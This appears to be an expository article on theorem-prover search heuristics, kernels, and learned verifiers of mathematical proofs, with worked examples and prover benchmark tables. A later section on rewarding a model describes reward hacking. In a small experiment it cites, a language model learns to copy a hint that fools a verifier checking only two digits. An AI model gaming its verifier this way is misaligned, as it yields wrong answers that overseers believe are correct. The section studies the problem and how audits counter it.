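# What proof search heuristics teach about trusting learned verifiers of mathematical reasoning

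## What search heuristics, learned verifiers and formal checkers do

Language models can write mathematical arguments many pages long, and anyone overseeing such a model must decide whether to believe them. The overseer can use a learned verifier or a formal checker. A learned verifier is a model trained to judge reasoning. It reads ordinary mathematical prose and returns a score or verdict, which is sometimes wrong. A formal checker is a small program that accepts or rejects an argument by fixed rules of logic, but a person or another program must first write the argument in a formal language.

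Automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs in formal logic, have long used a fallible score, called a search heuristic, to decide what to work on next and exact rules to decide what counts as a proof. Systems built on learned verifiers often use one fallible score for both purposes. The record of theorem provers is therefore evidence about how far an overseer can trust such a score, but this evidence is limited because provers never use the heuristic to decide that a proof is correct.

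### Formal proofs, proof assistants and kernels

A formal proof spells out every step, including the routine ones that a published proof leaves to the reader. Harrison's *Formal Proof* (*Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, December 2008) defines it as a proof written in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps and is usually designed so that a mechanical process can verify the proof. Proof assistants, such as Lean and HOL Light, are software that checks formal proofs and helps people write them.

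The kernel is the part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs. Hales's *Formal Proof* describes the kernel of HOL Light, which has fewer than 500 lines of code and ten rules of inference. One rule takes two established theorems, "a = b" and "b = c", and returns a third, "a = c". To apply it, the kernel compares the two occurrences of b. It needs no information about what the letters stand for or how anyone found the proof. A finished proof has finitely many steps of this kind, so checking it always ends.

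Users can add any automation, such as a procedure that takes an arithmetic identity and generates the inferences that prove it. The system lets only the kernel create theorems, so a faulty add-on may fail to deliver a proof but cannot produce a false theorem. In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the same arrangement for Lean, whose reference kernel has about 8,000 lines. They class everything outside the kernel as "untrusted search", whether a person, a program or a language model does it. Formal checking means acceptance by a kernel or by an independent program that applies the same rules. It can still go wrong if the kernel has a bug or the formal statement does not express what its author meant.

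The time needed to find a proof is much harder to bound. Most automated provers work in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists" applied to individual objects. A systematic search in this logic will eventually find a proof of any statement that follows from the assumptions. But no algorithm can tell in every case whether a statement does follow, so a search that has found nothing may be close to a proof or may run forever. In 1996 the prover EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that the logician Alfred Tarski and many of his students had failed to solve, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001). The run took eight days, by Hales's account, and nobody could have known beforehand that eight days would be enough.

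### The given-clause algorithm

The leading first-order provers work by contradiction. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (2021) describes how the prover negates the statement to be proved, turns the negation and the assumptions into clauses, and derives consequences until it reaches the empty clause. A clause is a list of simple statements joined by "or". The empty clause contains no statements, so it cannot be true, and deriving it means deriving a contradiction.

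A small example of the process is proving that the square of a/b, a fraction in lowest terms, is not 2. Q stands for "the square of a/b is 2", P for "a is even" and S for "b is even". The first three clauses below follow from elementary arithmetic, and the fourth is the negation of the goal. The logical pattern comes from *CIS587*, an artificial intelligence course at Temple University.

1. not Q, or P (if the square is 2, then a is even)
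2. not Q, or S (if the square is 2, then b is even)
3. not P, or not S (a and b are not both even, since the fraction is in lowest terms)
4. Q (the square is 2)

The prover needs one rule, resolution. If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, the rule removes both and joins what is left. Applying it to clauses 1 and 4 gives P.

The given-clause algorithm organises how this rule is used. McCune (2003) describes its main loop in the *OTTER 3.3 Reference Manual*, the handbook for a prover from Argonne National Laboratory. The prover picks the "best" clause from a waiting list, moves it to a list of usable clauses, and combines it with the others there. It adds the new clauses it keeps to the waiting list, and repeats the loop until the empty clause appears or the waiting list runs out.

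The heuristic determines which clause is "best". In the run below, all four clauses start on the waiting list. The score favours the clause with the fewest statements, and ties go to the older clause.

| Round | Clause picked | New clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4: Q | none (no usable clauses yet) |
| 2 | 1: not Q, or P | 5: P (with 4) |
| 3 | 5: P | none |
| 4 | 2: not Q, or S | 6: S (with 4) |
| 5 | 6: S | none |
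| 6 | 3: not P, or not S | 7: not Q, or not S (with 1); 8: not S (with 5); 9: not Q, or not P (with 2); 10: not P (with 6) |
| 7 | 8: not S | 11: not Q (with 2); the empty clause (with 6) |

The proof consists of the empty clause and the steps that led to it. Those steps show that if the square is 2, then a and b are both even, which is impossible. Clauses 7, 9, 10 and 11 also follow from the assumptions, but the proof does not use them.

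With a different score, the prover picks clauses in a different order. If it always picks the oldest clause, it needs nine rounds, and three of the nine picks contribute nothing. It also finds a different proof, which is one inference shorter. Both proofs are valid, because each new clause follows from its parents regardless of why the prover picked them. The order matters more as problems grow. On another four-clause problem, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 21-line brute-force derivation with an 8-line one that always works from the most recent result. It puts research problems at thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps.

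The usual hand-written scores are close to those in the example. Length is a natural measure because a short clause is "closer" to an empty one, as the notes for Temple University's *3203. Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* put it. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) describes provers that alternate between a queue sorted by age and one sorted by weight, meaning the number of symbols. The age queue keeps the selection fair, which means that no clause waits forever, as *Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems* (2020) notes of its own prover.

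Neither measure predicts well which clauses a proof will need. *ProofWatch* (2018), a study of guidance for the prover E, reports that the large majority of clauses picked by existing heuristics turn out to be useless for the proof at hand. A perfect heuristic would pick only clauses that appear in the eventual proof. Suda argues that nobody could compute such a heuristic in reasonable time, since it would practically remove the search from theorem proving. A prover such as Vampire can generate thousands to millions of clauses within seconds, so an elaborate score must also save more time than it takes to compute.

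### Kinds of learned verifier

Learned verifiers check solutions written in ordinary language, which has no fixed list of permitted steps. They differ in what they judge and what they return. Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64 and writes two steps. In step 1, it notes that the digit 6 appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In step 2, it cancels the 6s and gets 1/4. The answer is right, but step 2 is invalid, since the same method would turn 26/63 into 2/3, which is wrong.

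The table gives the output one would expect from each kind of verifier if it worked as intended. The numbers are illustrative.

| Kind of verifier | What it judges | Output for this solution |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | the solution as a whole, with the final answer as the standard | Yes |
| Outcome value model | the chance that a partial solution will reach the right answer | 0.9 after step 1, 0.99 after step 2 |
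| Process reward model | each step | step 1 correct, step 2 incorrect |
| Generative verifier | a step or a solution, after writing a critique | "Digits are not factors, so cancelling them is invalid"; step 2 incorrect |

These kinds of verifier overlap. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained three verifiers from one language model. The first gives only a final yes or no. The second marks every step before giving the final verdict. The third also writes a rationale for each mark, so it is both a process reward model and a generative verifier. Other process reward models return a number for each step instead of a word.

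What a verifier learns depends on the labels in its training data, and labeling individual steps by hand takes a lot of work. PRM800K, which Rahman and colleagues call the most widely used collection, needed 800,000 human judgments to cover 12,000 problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a less laborious method, which has a model continue a partial solution several times and labels the latest step with the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. This method fails on the example. If seven of eight continuations from the cancelled 6s end in 1/4, step 2 receives a label of 0.875. That label is a fair estimate of how likely the partial solution is to reach the right answer, but it is almost no evidence of whether the step is valid. A process reward model trained on such labels may therefore really be an outcome value model.

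### Three jobs for a score, and two kinds of error

A score can be used to order a search, accept a result, or reward a model in training. The given-clause algorithm uses its heuristic only to order the search. The heuristic determined that the prover would process P before "not P, or not S", but it did not affect whether the final contradiction was genuine.

Acceptance is the decision to treat a piece of reasoning as correct. A kernel makes this decision for formal proofs, and learned verifiers make it for informal ones, though sometimes nobody describes it that way. *GenSelect* (2025) traces the practice of using an outcome verifier to select the best of several solutions to work by Cobbe and colleagues in 2021. Ranking candidates orders a search if something else then checks them in that order, but it serves as acceptance when the system returns the top-ranked solution without a further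 check.

The third job is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces attempts and becomes more likely to produce those that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, distinguishes an outcome reward, which is 1 if the checker finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise, from a process reward, which adds up scores for the steps. If each valid step earns one point, the solution for 16/64 would earn the full outcome reward and half of the possible process reward. Outcome rewards are easy to compute, but they do not identify the step that caused success or failure. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark paper on mathematics and engineering problems, warns that training on final answers alone leaves a model prone to reward hacking through "lucky guesses", meaning that it earns the reward without the sound reasoning the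 reward was supposed to measure.

One training scheme illustrates the third job. Rahman and colleagues have a model write 16 solutions to a problem, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. They then subtract the group's average from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier approves 4 of the 16, each approved solution gets about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6, and training makes the approved text more probable and the rejected text less so. If one of the four contains the cancelled 6s, it is reinforced as strongly as each of the three sound ones. A kernel's verdict can also serve as the reward, and Freer and Subramanian recommend it as unambiguous feedback for training.

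A checker can make two kinds of error: a false acceptance, where it approves an incorrect proof or step, and a false rejection, where it rejects a correct one. Human referees make both. Harrison cites a false acceptance, Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map), which mathematicians accepted in 1879 and found to be flawed a decade later. Rahman and colleagues saw both errors in a learned verifier when they gave it the correct final answer to help it. It passed flawed steps in solutions that ended with the right answer and failed sound steps in solutions that ended with a wrong one. Judging a verifier requires both error rates, since one that approves everything never makes a false rejection. A kernel that rejects a proof with a gap has not made a false rejection, even if the theorem is true, because it checks only the proof it is given.

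Of the three jobs, ordering a search is the one theorem provers have done for decades. OTTER was first released to other researchers in May 1988, and McCune notes that its predecessors AURA and LMA/ITP already used the given-clause algorithm. The heuristics are still surprisingly simple. Suda observes that state-of-the-art provers still mostly choose the next clause without regard to how the search has gone so far.

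## Theory: what an error costs in each job

Theorem provers can use crude heuristics because a bad search order can delay or prevent a proof but cannot make the prover accept a false theorem. Errors do more harm when we use a score to decide which proofs to believe or which behaviour to reinforce, and elementary algebra shows how much more.

### Ordering a search

Provers such as E combine clauses using sound inference rules, as Schulz (2026) explains in *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness*. A rule is sound if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Every clause on the waiting list therefore follows from the assumptions and the negated goal, even if the prover picks clauses at random.

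Informal reasoning has no such protection, which is the main limit of the analogy between search heuristics and learned verifiers. A language model can propose a false step, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64, that no sound rule would put on a prover's waiting list. If that step is mistakenly ranked above valid ones, a system that follows the ranking will build on it. A search heuristic only has to pick out useful consequences, but a verifier of informal steps also has to detect false ones. The experience of theorem provers therefore applies directly only when an exact check follows, as when a model searches for a proof in Lean and the kernel checks the result.

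Bad ordering can still stop a prover from finding a proof that exists. A prover is complete if it eventually proves every statement that follows from the assumptions. This requires strong enough inference rules and fair selection. Selection is fair if the prover eventually picks every clause, except those that have become superfluous and can be dropped. Always picking the oldest clause is fair because only finitely many clauses are older than any given one.

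Symbol counting is also fair. A problem uses finitely many symbols, so there are only finitely many clauses of, say, ten symbols or fewer, ignoring the names of variables. The prover may pick all the others before a given ten-symbol clause, but it must then pick that one. The prover must remove duplicates for this argument to hold, because otherwise it could keep deriving and picking fresh copies of the same short clauses. Schulz experiments with a score that counts any term from the goal as a single symbol, however long it is. This score is still fair because a goal contains only finitely many such terms.

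A learned score may lack this property, because a trained model can rank infinitely many clauses above a given one. The following four clauses show what can happen.

1. P(a)
2. P(x) implies P(f(x)), for every x
3. Q
4. not Q

One can read P(x) as "x is a whole number", a as 0 and f as "add one". Clauses 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the proof takes a single inference. But suppose a model has learned from earlier proofs to rank clauses about P above the others. The prover picks clauses 1 and 2 and derives P(f(a)), which means that 1 is a whole number. Picking that clause gives P(f(f(a))), and so on without end. There is always another clause about P to pick, so the prover never picks Q or "not Q". Every clause it derives is valid, but none helps it reach the contradiction.

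The remedy is to pick every fifth clause by age and the rest by score.

| Round | Picked by | Clause picked | New clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | score | P(a) | none |
| 2 | score | P(x) implies P(f(x)) | P(f(a)) |
| 3 | score | P(f(a)) | P(f(f(a))) |
| 4 | score | P(f(f(a))) | P(f(f(f(a)))) |
| 5 | age | Q | none |
| 6–9 | score | the next four P-clauses | four more P-clauses |
| 10 | age | not Q | the empty clause (with Q) |

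Symbol counting would have needed only two rounds, since Q and "not Q" have one symbol each if negation signs do not count.

An age queue guarantees that every clause is eventually picked, but the wait can be long. If every k-th pick goes to the oldest clause, a clause with n older ones ahead of it waits at most k(n + 1) rounds. Schulz's baseline picks ten clauses by symbol count and then one by age, so a clause with 100,000 older ones ahead of it could wait 1.1 million rounds, and people run provers for only seconds or minutes. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* notes that hand-written heuristics work best with a mix of age and size. Yet the neural guidance studied in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) does well in runs of about twelve seconds with a single queue ordered by a learned score and nothing to enforce fairness. In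 a run that short, an age queue doesn't help a clause whose turn would come after an hour.

### Pruning a search

Ordering delays a clause, while pruning deletes it. Some deletions are harmless. *Coming to Terms with Quantified Reasoning* (2016) describes provers that delete clauses when a newly derived one makes them redundant. For example, a prover that has derived P(x) for every x can delete P(a), because any proof that uses P(a) can use P(x) instead.

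Deleting a clause because of a low score carries no such guarantee. If a filter removes Q from the four clauses above, the other three are consistent, so no order of selection will produce a contradiction. An age queue cannot help, since Q is no longer in it. Robert Veroff used a hand-written filter of this kind in runs of the prover Prover9 that lasted several days, discarding every clause above a certain weight. Goertzel, Chvalovský and colleagues (2021) write in *Fast and Slow Enigmas and Parental Guidance* that this "often helps, but counterexamples are common".

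Their own system is more cautious. A model looks at the two parents of each new clause and estimates whether the inference is likely to be useful. If the estimate is too low, the clause goes into a "freezer", and the prover takes it out again if the waiting list runs empty. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023) explains that the clause is kept because the model might be mistaken. The freezer protects completeness only in searches that would otherwise run out of clauses, so *The Isabelle ENIGMA* (2022) is too generous when it describes the mechanism as complete. If the contradiction in the example depended on a frozen clause, that clause would never come back, because the endless supply of P-clauses would keep the waiting list from running empty.

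A prover that keeps every clause can still lose a proof by restricting how it uses them. *Selecting the Selection* (Reger, Suda and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. With the letters changed, its clauses are "R or S", "R or not S", "not R or S" and "not R or not S", which cannot all be true. To save work, the prover may use each clause only through one selected part. Suppose it selects S in the first, R in the second, "not R" in the third and "not S" in the fourth. It can then make only two inferences, "R or not R" and "S or not S". Both are always true and therefore useless, so the search ends without finding the contradiction.

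Reger and colleagues nevertheless recommend selection rules that give up completeness. In their experiments, the prover Vampire used such rules to solve hard problems that other methods missed, because the search grew more slowly. A lost proof matters less if someone can run the prover again with other settings.

Pruning does allow one kind of false conclusion. When a complete prover empties its waiting list without finding a contradiction, it has shown that the statement does not follow from the assumptions. After pruning, an empty list does not show this. Vampire therefore detects settings that make it incomplete and reports "unknown" in this case, according to *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction* (2024). Goertzel and colleagues take a similar precaution with another of their filters, which gives rejected clauses a very poor score instead of deleting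 them, so that E does not wrongly report that no proof exists.

### Accepting a proof

When a score decides which proofs to accept, the share of accepted proofs that are correct depends on three numbers:

- p is the share of the submitted proofs that are correct.
- t is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct proof.
- f is the chance that it accepts an incorrect one, which is the false-acceptance rate.

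Of all submitted proofs, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is incorrect and accepted. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a model attempts hard problems and 1% of its proofs are correct. A verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of incorrect ones. Out of 10,000 proofs, 100 are correct and the verifier accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 incorrect ones. Only about 15% of the 585 accepted proofs are therefore correct.

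If f is one in a million, the same 10,000 proofs yield 90 correct acceptances and on average 0.01 incorrect ones, so about 99.99% of accepted proofs are correct. The one-in-a-million figure is illustrative, not a measured rate for any formal checker. A formal checker's f would have to include theorems that someone stated wrongly in the formal language.

With p at 1%, the false-acceptance rate f matters far more than t. For half of the accepted proofs to be correct, f must be about 0.9%, and for 99% to be correct, about 1 in 11,000. If f is one in a million, halving t to 45% would mean rejecting many more correct proofs but would hardly change the reliability of the accepted ones.

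The formula also shows why a verifier's reliability does not carry over from one set of problems to another. When the verifier with the 5% false-acceptance rate is tested on equal numbers of correct and incorrect proofs, 95% of the proofs it accepts are correct. On the hard problems, that figure falls to 15%, even with the same t and f. In practice, f may well be higher on hard problems, because errors in difficult proofs can be harder to spot.

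### Choosing among many attempts

An obvious response to a low p is to let the model try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, a thousand attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. But the system still has to pick it out. Iyengar (2026) works out the chance of success in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for a system that draws N attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random. In the letters used above, with s = pt + (1 − p)f for the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, it is

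(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted proofs that are correct. Iyengar calls it the precision ceiling because no number of attempts can raise the success rate above it. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as N grows. With p at 1% and t at 90%, the formula gives these results.

| Attempts | At least one is correct | The submitted one is correct, f = 5% | The submitted one is correct, f = one in a million |
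|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 15.3% | 59.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 15.4% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts show the same kind of gap. Iyengar reports that on MATH, a collection of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produces a correct answer to 98% of the problems, but its most common answer is correct for only about 43%.

If the verifier rejects many attempts at a problem before it accepts one, the problem is probably hard for the model, so p is low and the accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Mining or Synthesis?* for a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. They treat one acceptance in N attempts as an acceptance rate of 1/N. When f is 5%, their formula gives a 5% chance that the accepted answer is wrong after two attempts, 37% after eight and 79% after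 sixteen.

Rao and colleagues also had human experts re-examine accepted answers. The experts found 28% of them wrong when the first acceptance came on the second attempt, 35% when it came on the third or fourth, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth. Two language models judging the same question also found a rise, but their error rates were roughly half the experts' or lower. A team that measured its verifier's errors with another language model would have underestimated them.

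Many systems submit the attempt with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. This favours wrong answers that the verifier badly overrates, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and all of these score 0.8. Almost all wrong answers score 0.2, but one answer in 200 is wrong and scores 0.99 because the verifier misses the error. The highest-scoring answer is correct 50% of the time with one attempt, 95% with ten, 61% with a hundred and less than 1% with a thousand.

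That example is extreme, since only wrong answers get the highest score. Iyengar proves more generally that as the number of attempts grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers in the highest range of scores that occurs. If correct answers dominate that range, picking the top score beats picking at random among accepted answers. A verifier's average accuracy is not enough to tell whether they do, since very few answers score that high.

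Independent errors raise the ceiling only if they are independent between several checks of the same proof. The table above already assumes that the attempts are independent of one another, and this does not remove the ceiling. Suppose three verifiers each have t at 90% and f at 5%, make their errors independently, and must all accept a proof. Together they accept 73% of correct proofs and about 1 in 8,000 incorrect ones. The share of accepted proofs that are correct rises from 15% to 98%. If the three verifiers always make the same mistakes, the share stays at 15%.

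Actual verifiers share many of their mistakes. Iyengar finds that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, fool at least six of eight language-model judges. Even a small share of such errors can make a panel unreliable if few of the submitted proofs are correct. If 1% of submitted proofs are correct and 1% of the incorrect ones fool every judge, about half the proofs the panel accepts will be incorrect, even if it accepts every correct proof and catches every other error.

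Adding judges can lower the precision ceiling. When most judges would accept a proof, a majority vote tends to make acceptance almost certain, whether or not the proof is correct. Iyengar shows that a vote lowers the ceiling exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The judges in the study met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

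### Rewarding a model

When a verifier supplies the reward, training makes the model produce more of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The false-acceptance rate f can therefore rise even if the verifier stays the same, because f is an average over the wrong answers the model produces.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this process in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, published in September. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. They divide the accepted answers into correct ones and "hacks", which are accepted but wrong. Let A be the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, which is also the average reward, and let h be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The chance that an answer is correct is then

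C = A(1 − h).

Training pushes A up, but the reward does not depend on h. Suppose A rises from 50% to 60% while h rises from 20% to 25%. Correctness then rises from 40% to 45%, so the model has improved even though hacks are a larger share of what the verifier accepts. If h rises to 40% instead, correctness falls to 36%, but the reward is the same as in the first case.

Moya and colleagues state the general condition in terms of rates of change. Correctness falls while reward rises at any moment when

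A × (rate of change of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of change of A).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from accepting answers more often. Under the paper's assumptions, the inequality holds at some point in training if and only if some later model has higher reward but lower correctness than an earlier one.

Their second result explains why h might grow in the first place. Let u, v and w be the directions in which one would adjust the model's parameters to make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely, respectively. (Formally, each is the gradient of the logarithm of that group's probability.) The hacked share grows exactly when

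(v − u)·(u − w) + h|v − u|² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and it grows with h because more of the reward goes to hacks when they make up more of the accepted answers. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the adjustments that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers, as might happen if both depend on a confident style. If it is negative and large enough to outweigh the second term, the hacked share shrinks. In the simplest case, with one question and one possible answer of each kind, hacks gain on correct answers exactly when they are already more common.

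These results assume that the verifier, the set of questions and the standard of correctness stay fixed, and that the verifier accepts every correct answer. They also assume that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in continuous time, whereas real training takes finite steps based on random samples. The conditions describe a single moment, so growth in hacking at the start may not continue.

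In theory, an imperfect verifier does not necessarily ruin a model. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were hacks at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

They also tried a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which does not satisfy the assumption of exact gradients. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question contained a hint with those two right and earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers but only 2.2% were correct, which put the false-acceptance rate at about 99%. The experiment shows that the mechanism also occurs in ordinary training,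 but not how common the problem is, because the researchers built the loophole and supplied hints that exploited it.

The training record alone cannot reveal such a problem. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with the same verifier and the same random choices. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are hacks. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so the model receives the same updates and the two records are identical. An alarm based only on the record must therefore go off in both cases or in neither. Someone who knows more about the task may be able to rule out one of the cases, but further verdicts from the same verifier will not help.

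Audits that reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct do help. Moya and colleagues used them to push the language model away from hacks without slowing the growth of its reward. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Their audits were always right, which is easy to arrange for strings of digits. For long mathematical proofs, audits would require experts or formal checking.

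## Comparisons of hand-written heuristics in first-order provers

A search heuristic cannot make a sound prover accept a false theorem, so developers compare heuristics by how many problems a prover solves in a fixed time. For many years, most of their advice was folklore. Schulz and Möhrmann (2016) tested it in *Performance of Clause Selection Heuristics for Saturation-Based Theorem Proving*. They noted that nobody had published a systematic comparison, although practical experience left no doubt that the choice of heuristic was crucial.

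### The standard scores

The two basic scores for a clause are its age and its weight, which is the number of symbols it contains. A prover that picks clauses by age explores short derivations before long ones. In Vampire, a clause's age is the number of inference steps between it and the assumptions, so two clauses derived minutes apart can have the same age.

*Layered Clause Selection for Saturation-Based Theorem Proving* (Gleiss and Suda, 2020) gives several reasons to prefer light clauses besides their closeness to the empty clause. Light clauses take less time to process, tend to produce clauses that are also light, and on average are better at simplifying other clauses.

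Goal-directed scores, unlike age and weight, depend on what the prover is trying to prove. One such score in E counts symbols but gives a lower weight to those that occur in the statement to be proved. Suppose the goal contains P and a but not R or b, and that goal symbols count 1 and all others 3. P(a) and R(b) each have two symbols, but P(a) scores 2 and R(b) scores 6, so the prover picks P(a) first. Vampire can instead multiply the weight of every clause that does not descend from the goal, for example by ten.

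Gleiss and Suda also use a finer measure of distance. The goal has level 0, assumptions that share suitable symbols with it have level 1, assumptions linked to those have level 2, and so on. A derived clause takes the lowest level among its parents, so it has level 0 exactly when the goal is one of its ancestors.

Most provers combine scores by alternating between queues in a fixed ratio, such as ten clauses by weight to one by age. OTTER already mixed age and weight this way. Its successor, Prover9, has a longer cycle. By default, it picks one clause by age for every eight by other criteria, unless the user supplies hints (Prover9 manual, 2009).

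### Fourteen heuristics on 13,774 problems

Schulz and Möhrmann ran E with 14 heuristics on 13,774 first-order problems from TPTP, the standard library of test problems for automated provers. All the problems were known or assumed to be provable, and each run had 300 seconds on a single thread. Thirteen heuristics used one score or a mix of two and were chosen to test particular beliefs. The fourteenth, "Evolved", interleaved five scores. It came from a line of work described in *Breeding Theorem Proving Heuristics with Genetic Algorithms* (Schäfer and Schulz, 2015), in which a program repeatedly varies and recombines the most successful heuristics.

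| Heuristic | Problems solved | Share | Solved by no other heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age alone | 4,930 | 35.8% | 17 |
| Symbol count, all symbols equal | 5,340 | 38.8% | 0 |
| Symbol count, three variants with unequal weights | 4,972 to 5,326 | 36.1% to 38.7% | 5, 17 and 13 |
| Goal-directed symbol count | 4,998 | 36.3% | 12 |
| Symbol count, initial clauses first | 6,071 | 44.1% | 13 |
| Symbol count and age, 2 to 1 | 7,220 | 52.4% | 24 |
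| Symbol count and age, 5 to 1 | 7,331 | 53.2% | 3 |
| Symbol count and age, 10 to 1 | 7,385 | 53.6% | 1 |
| Symbol count and age, 15 to 1 | 7,287 | 52.9% | 6 |
| Goal-directed count and age, 5 to 1 | 7,379 | 53.6% | 62 |
| Symbol count and age, 10 to 1, initial clauses first | 7,467 | 54.2% | 31 |
| Evolved | 8,423 | 61.2% | 593 |

Developers agreed that selection by age alone was awful and that preferring small clauses was good. The results mostly support this, but the gap between the two is only three percentage points. The gap is much wider on problems that consist entirely of equations, where age alone solved 32% and symbol counting solved 63%.

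Interleaving the two scores made far more difference than choosing between them. The exact ratio hardly mattered overall, as the results for all four ratios were within about 1.2 points of one another. E did best at ten to one, while OTTER's developers had recommended five to one. Purely equational problems were again the exception, as E solved 60% of them at two to one and 70% at fifteen to one.

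The results also supported the belief that a prover should process all the initial clauses early. Doing so added 5.3 points to symbol counting but only 0.6 to the ten-to-one mix. Goal direction on its own did slightly worse than plain symbol counting. Combined with age, it solved 48 more problems than plain symbol counting combined with age at the same ratio, and 62 that no other heuristic solved.

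Schulz and Möhrmann found no evidence that preferring clauses with orientable equations helps, even on purely equational problems, where it should have helped most. The developers of DISCOUNT, an older prover for equations, had recommended this preference. An equation is orientable if one side is simpler than the other by the prover's fixed ordering, so that the prover can use it as a one-way rule. For instance, the prover can always replace x + 0 with x, but it can't orient x + y = y + x. The preference is plausible because one-way rules simplify the search.

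The percentages in the table measure how often E found a proof within 300 seconds. They cannot be used to calculate a false-acceptance rate, because a heuristic does not accept anything. The 5,351 problems that Evolved left unsolved are not errors, since E returned no verdict on them.

The percentages also depend on the mix of problems in the library, as the equational problems show. The 300-second time limit affects them less than one might expect, because about 80% of the proofs appeared within the first second, with little variation between heuristics.

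### Why interleaving beats two separate runs

Mixing age and weight in a single run of E worked much better than running E twice, once with each score. E solved 4,930 problems with age alone and 5,340 with symbol counting alone, but 3,941 of these were the same, so the two runs together covered 6,329. The ten-to-one mix solved 7,385 in half the total time. At least 1,056 of those were problems E had solved with neither score alone, so the mix does not do well only because some problems suit age and others suit weight.

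The likely reason is that many proofs need both kinds of pick. Suppose a problem has 20 assumptions, and its proof starts from the last one in line, which has 30 symbols. The proof continues with five short steps, each of which combines the latest result with another assumption and gives a clause of five symbols. Meanwhile, the other assumptions generate millions of irrelevant clauses with ten symbols each.

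If the prover selects clauses by symbol count, it must process the millions of lighter clauses before it reaches the bulky assumption. If it selects by age, it reaches the assumption on the 20th pick, but each consequence then goes to the back of the queue. If each generation of clauses is ten times as large as the one before, the prover must process 222,220 older clauses before it reaches the result of the fifth step. With the ten-to-one mix, the prover takes all 20 assumptions from the age queue within its first 220 picks. Each five-symbol consequence then goes to the front of the weight queue, and the prover completes the proof a few picks later.

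Roughly a third of the age queue's benefit could come from reaching the initial clauses early. Compared with plain symbol counting, adding the age queue solved 2,045 more problems in the experiment, while processing the initial clauses first, with no age queue, solved 731 more. The rest of the benefit probably comes from processing old derived clauses that symbol counting would have left waiting.

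### How many picks end up in the proof

Schulz and Möhrmann also measured given-clause utilization, the share of picked clauses that appear in the finished proof, because the number of solved problems is a poor measure of how close a heuristic is to ideal. A perfect heuristic would score 1. In the small example about the square of a/b, the prover that favoured short clauses used all seven clauses it picked, scoring 1. The prover that always picked the oldest clause used six of nine, scoring 0.67.

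Schulz and Möhrmann compared four heuristics (age, symbol counting, the ten-to-one mix and Evolved) on about 2,000 non-trivial problems that all four solved. The heuristics ranked in the same order as in the table above, which supports the measure. But the shares were low for all four heuristics, even though problems that age alone can solve are among the easier ones.

The size of the search helps to explain this. The number of waiting clauses grows roughly with the square of the number processed, and after 300 seconds E has about 30 million to choose from. A great many are short, and length and age are weak predictors of which of these a particular proof will need. A heuristic that includes an age queue also devotes a fixed share of its picks to old clauses, whether or not they look promising.

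A heuristic can therefore be wrong about most of its picks and still be the best one available. But the measure can be computed only after a proof is found, and it ignores how long each pick takes. Schulz and Möhrmann concluded that there was great potential for improvement and suggested learning heuristics from earlier proofs, an approach that Chvalovský and colleagues, among others, have since pursued.

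### No single best ratio

In *Old or Heavy?*, Rawson and Reger (2019) examined the age-weight ratio more closely by running Vampire for one second per problem with each of 29 ratios. They studied the 7,947 problems that at least one ratio solved after a genuine search. The best ratio, which selects one clause by age for every five by weight, solved 92.0% of them, and every ratio from 1:1 to 1:12 solved at least 90%. The most extreme ratio, 1:1024, solved only 73.1%, but it solved 23 problems that no other ratio did, compared with two for the best ratio.

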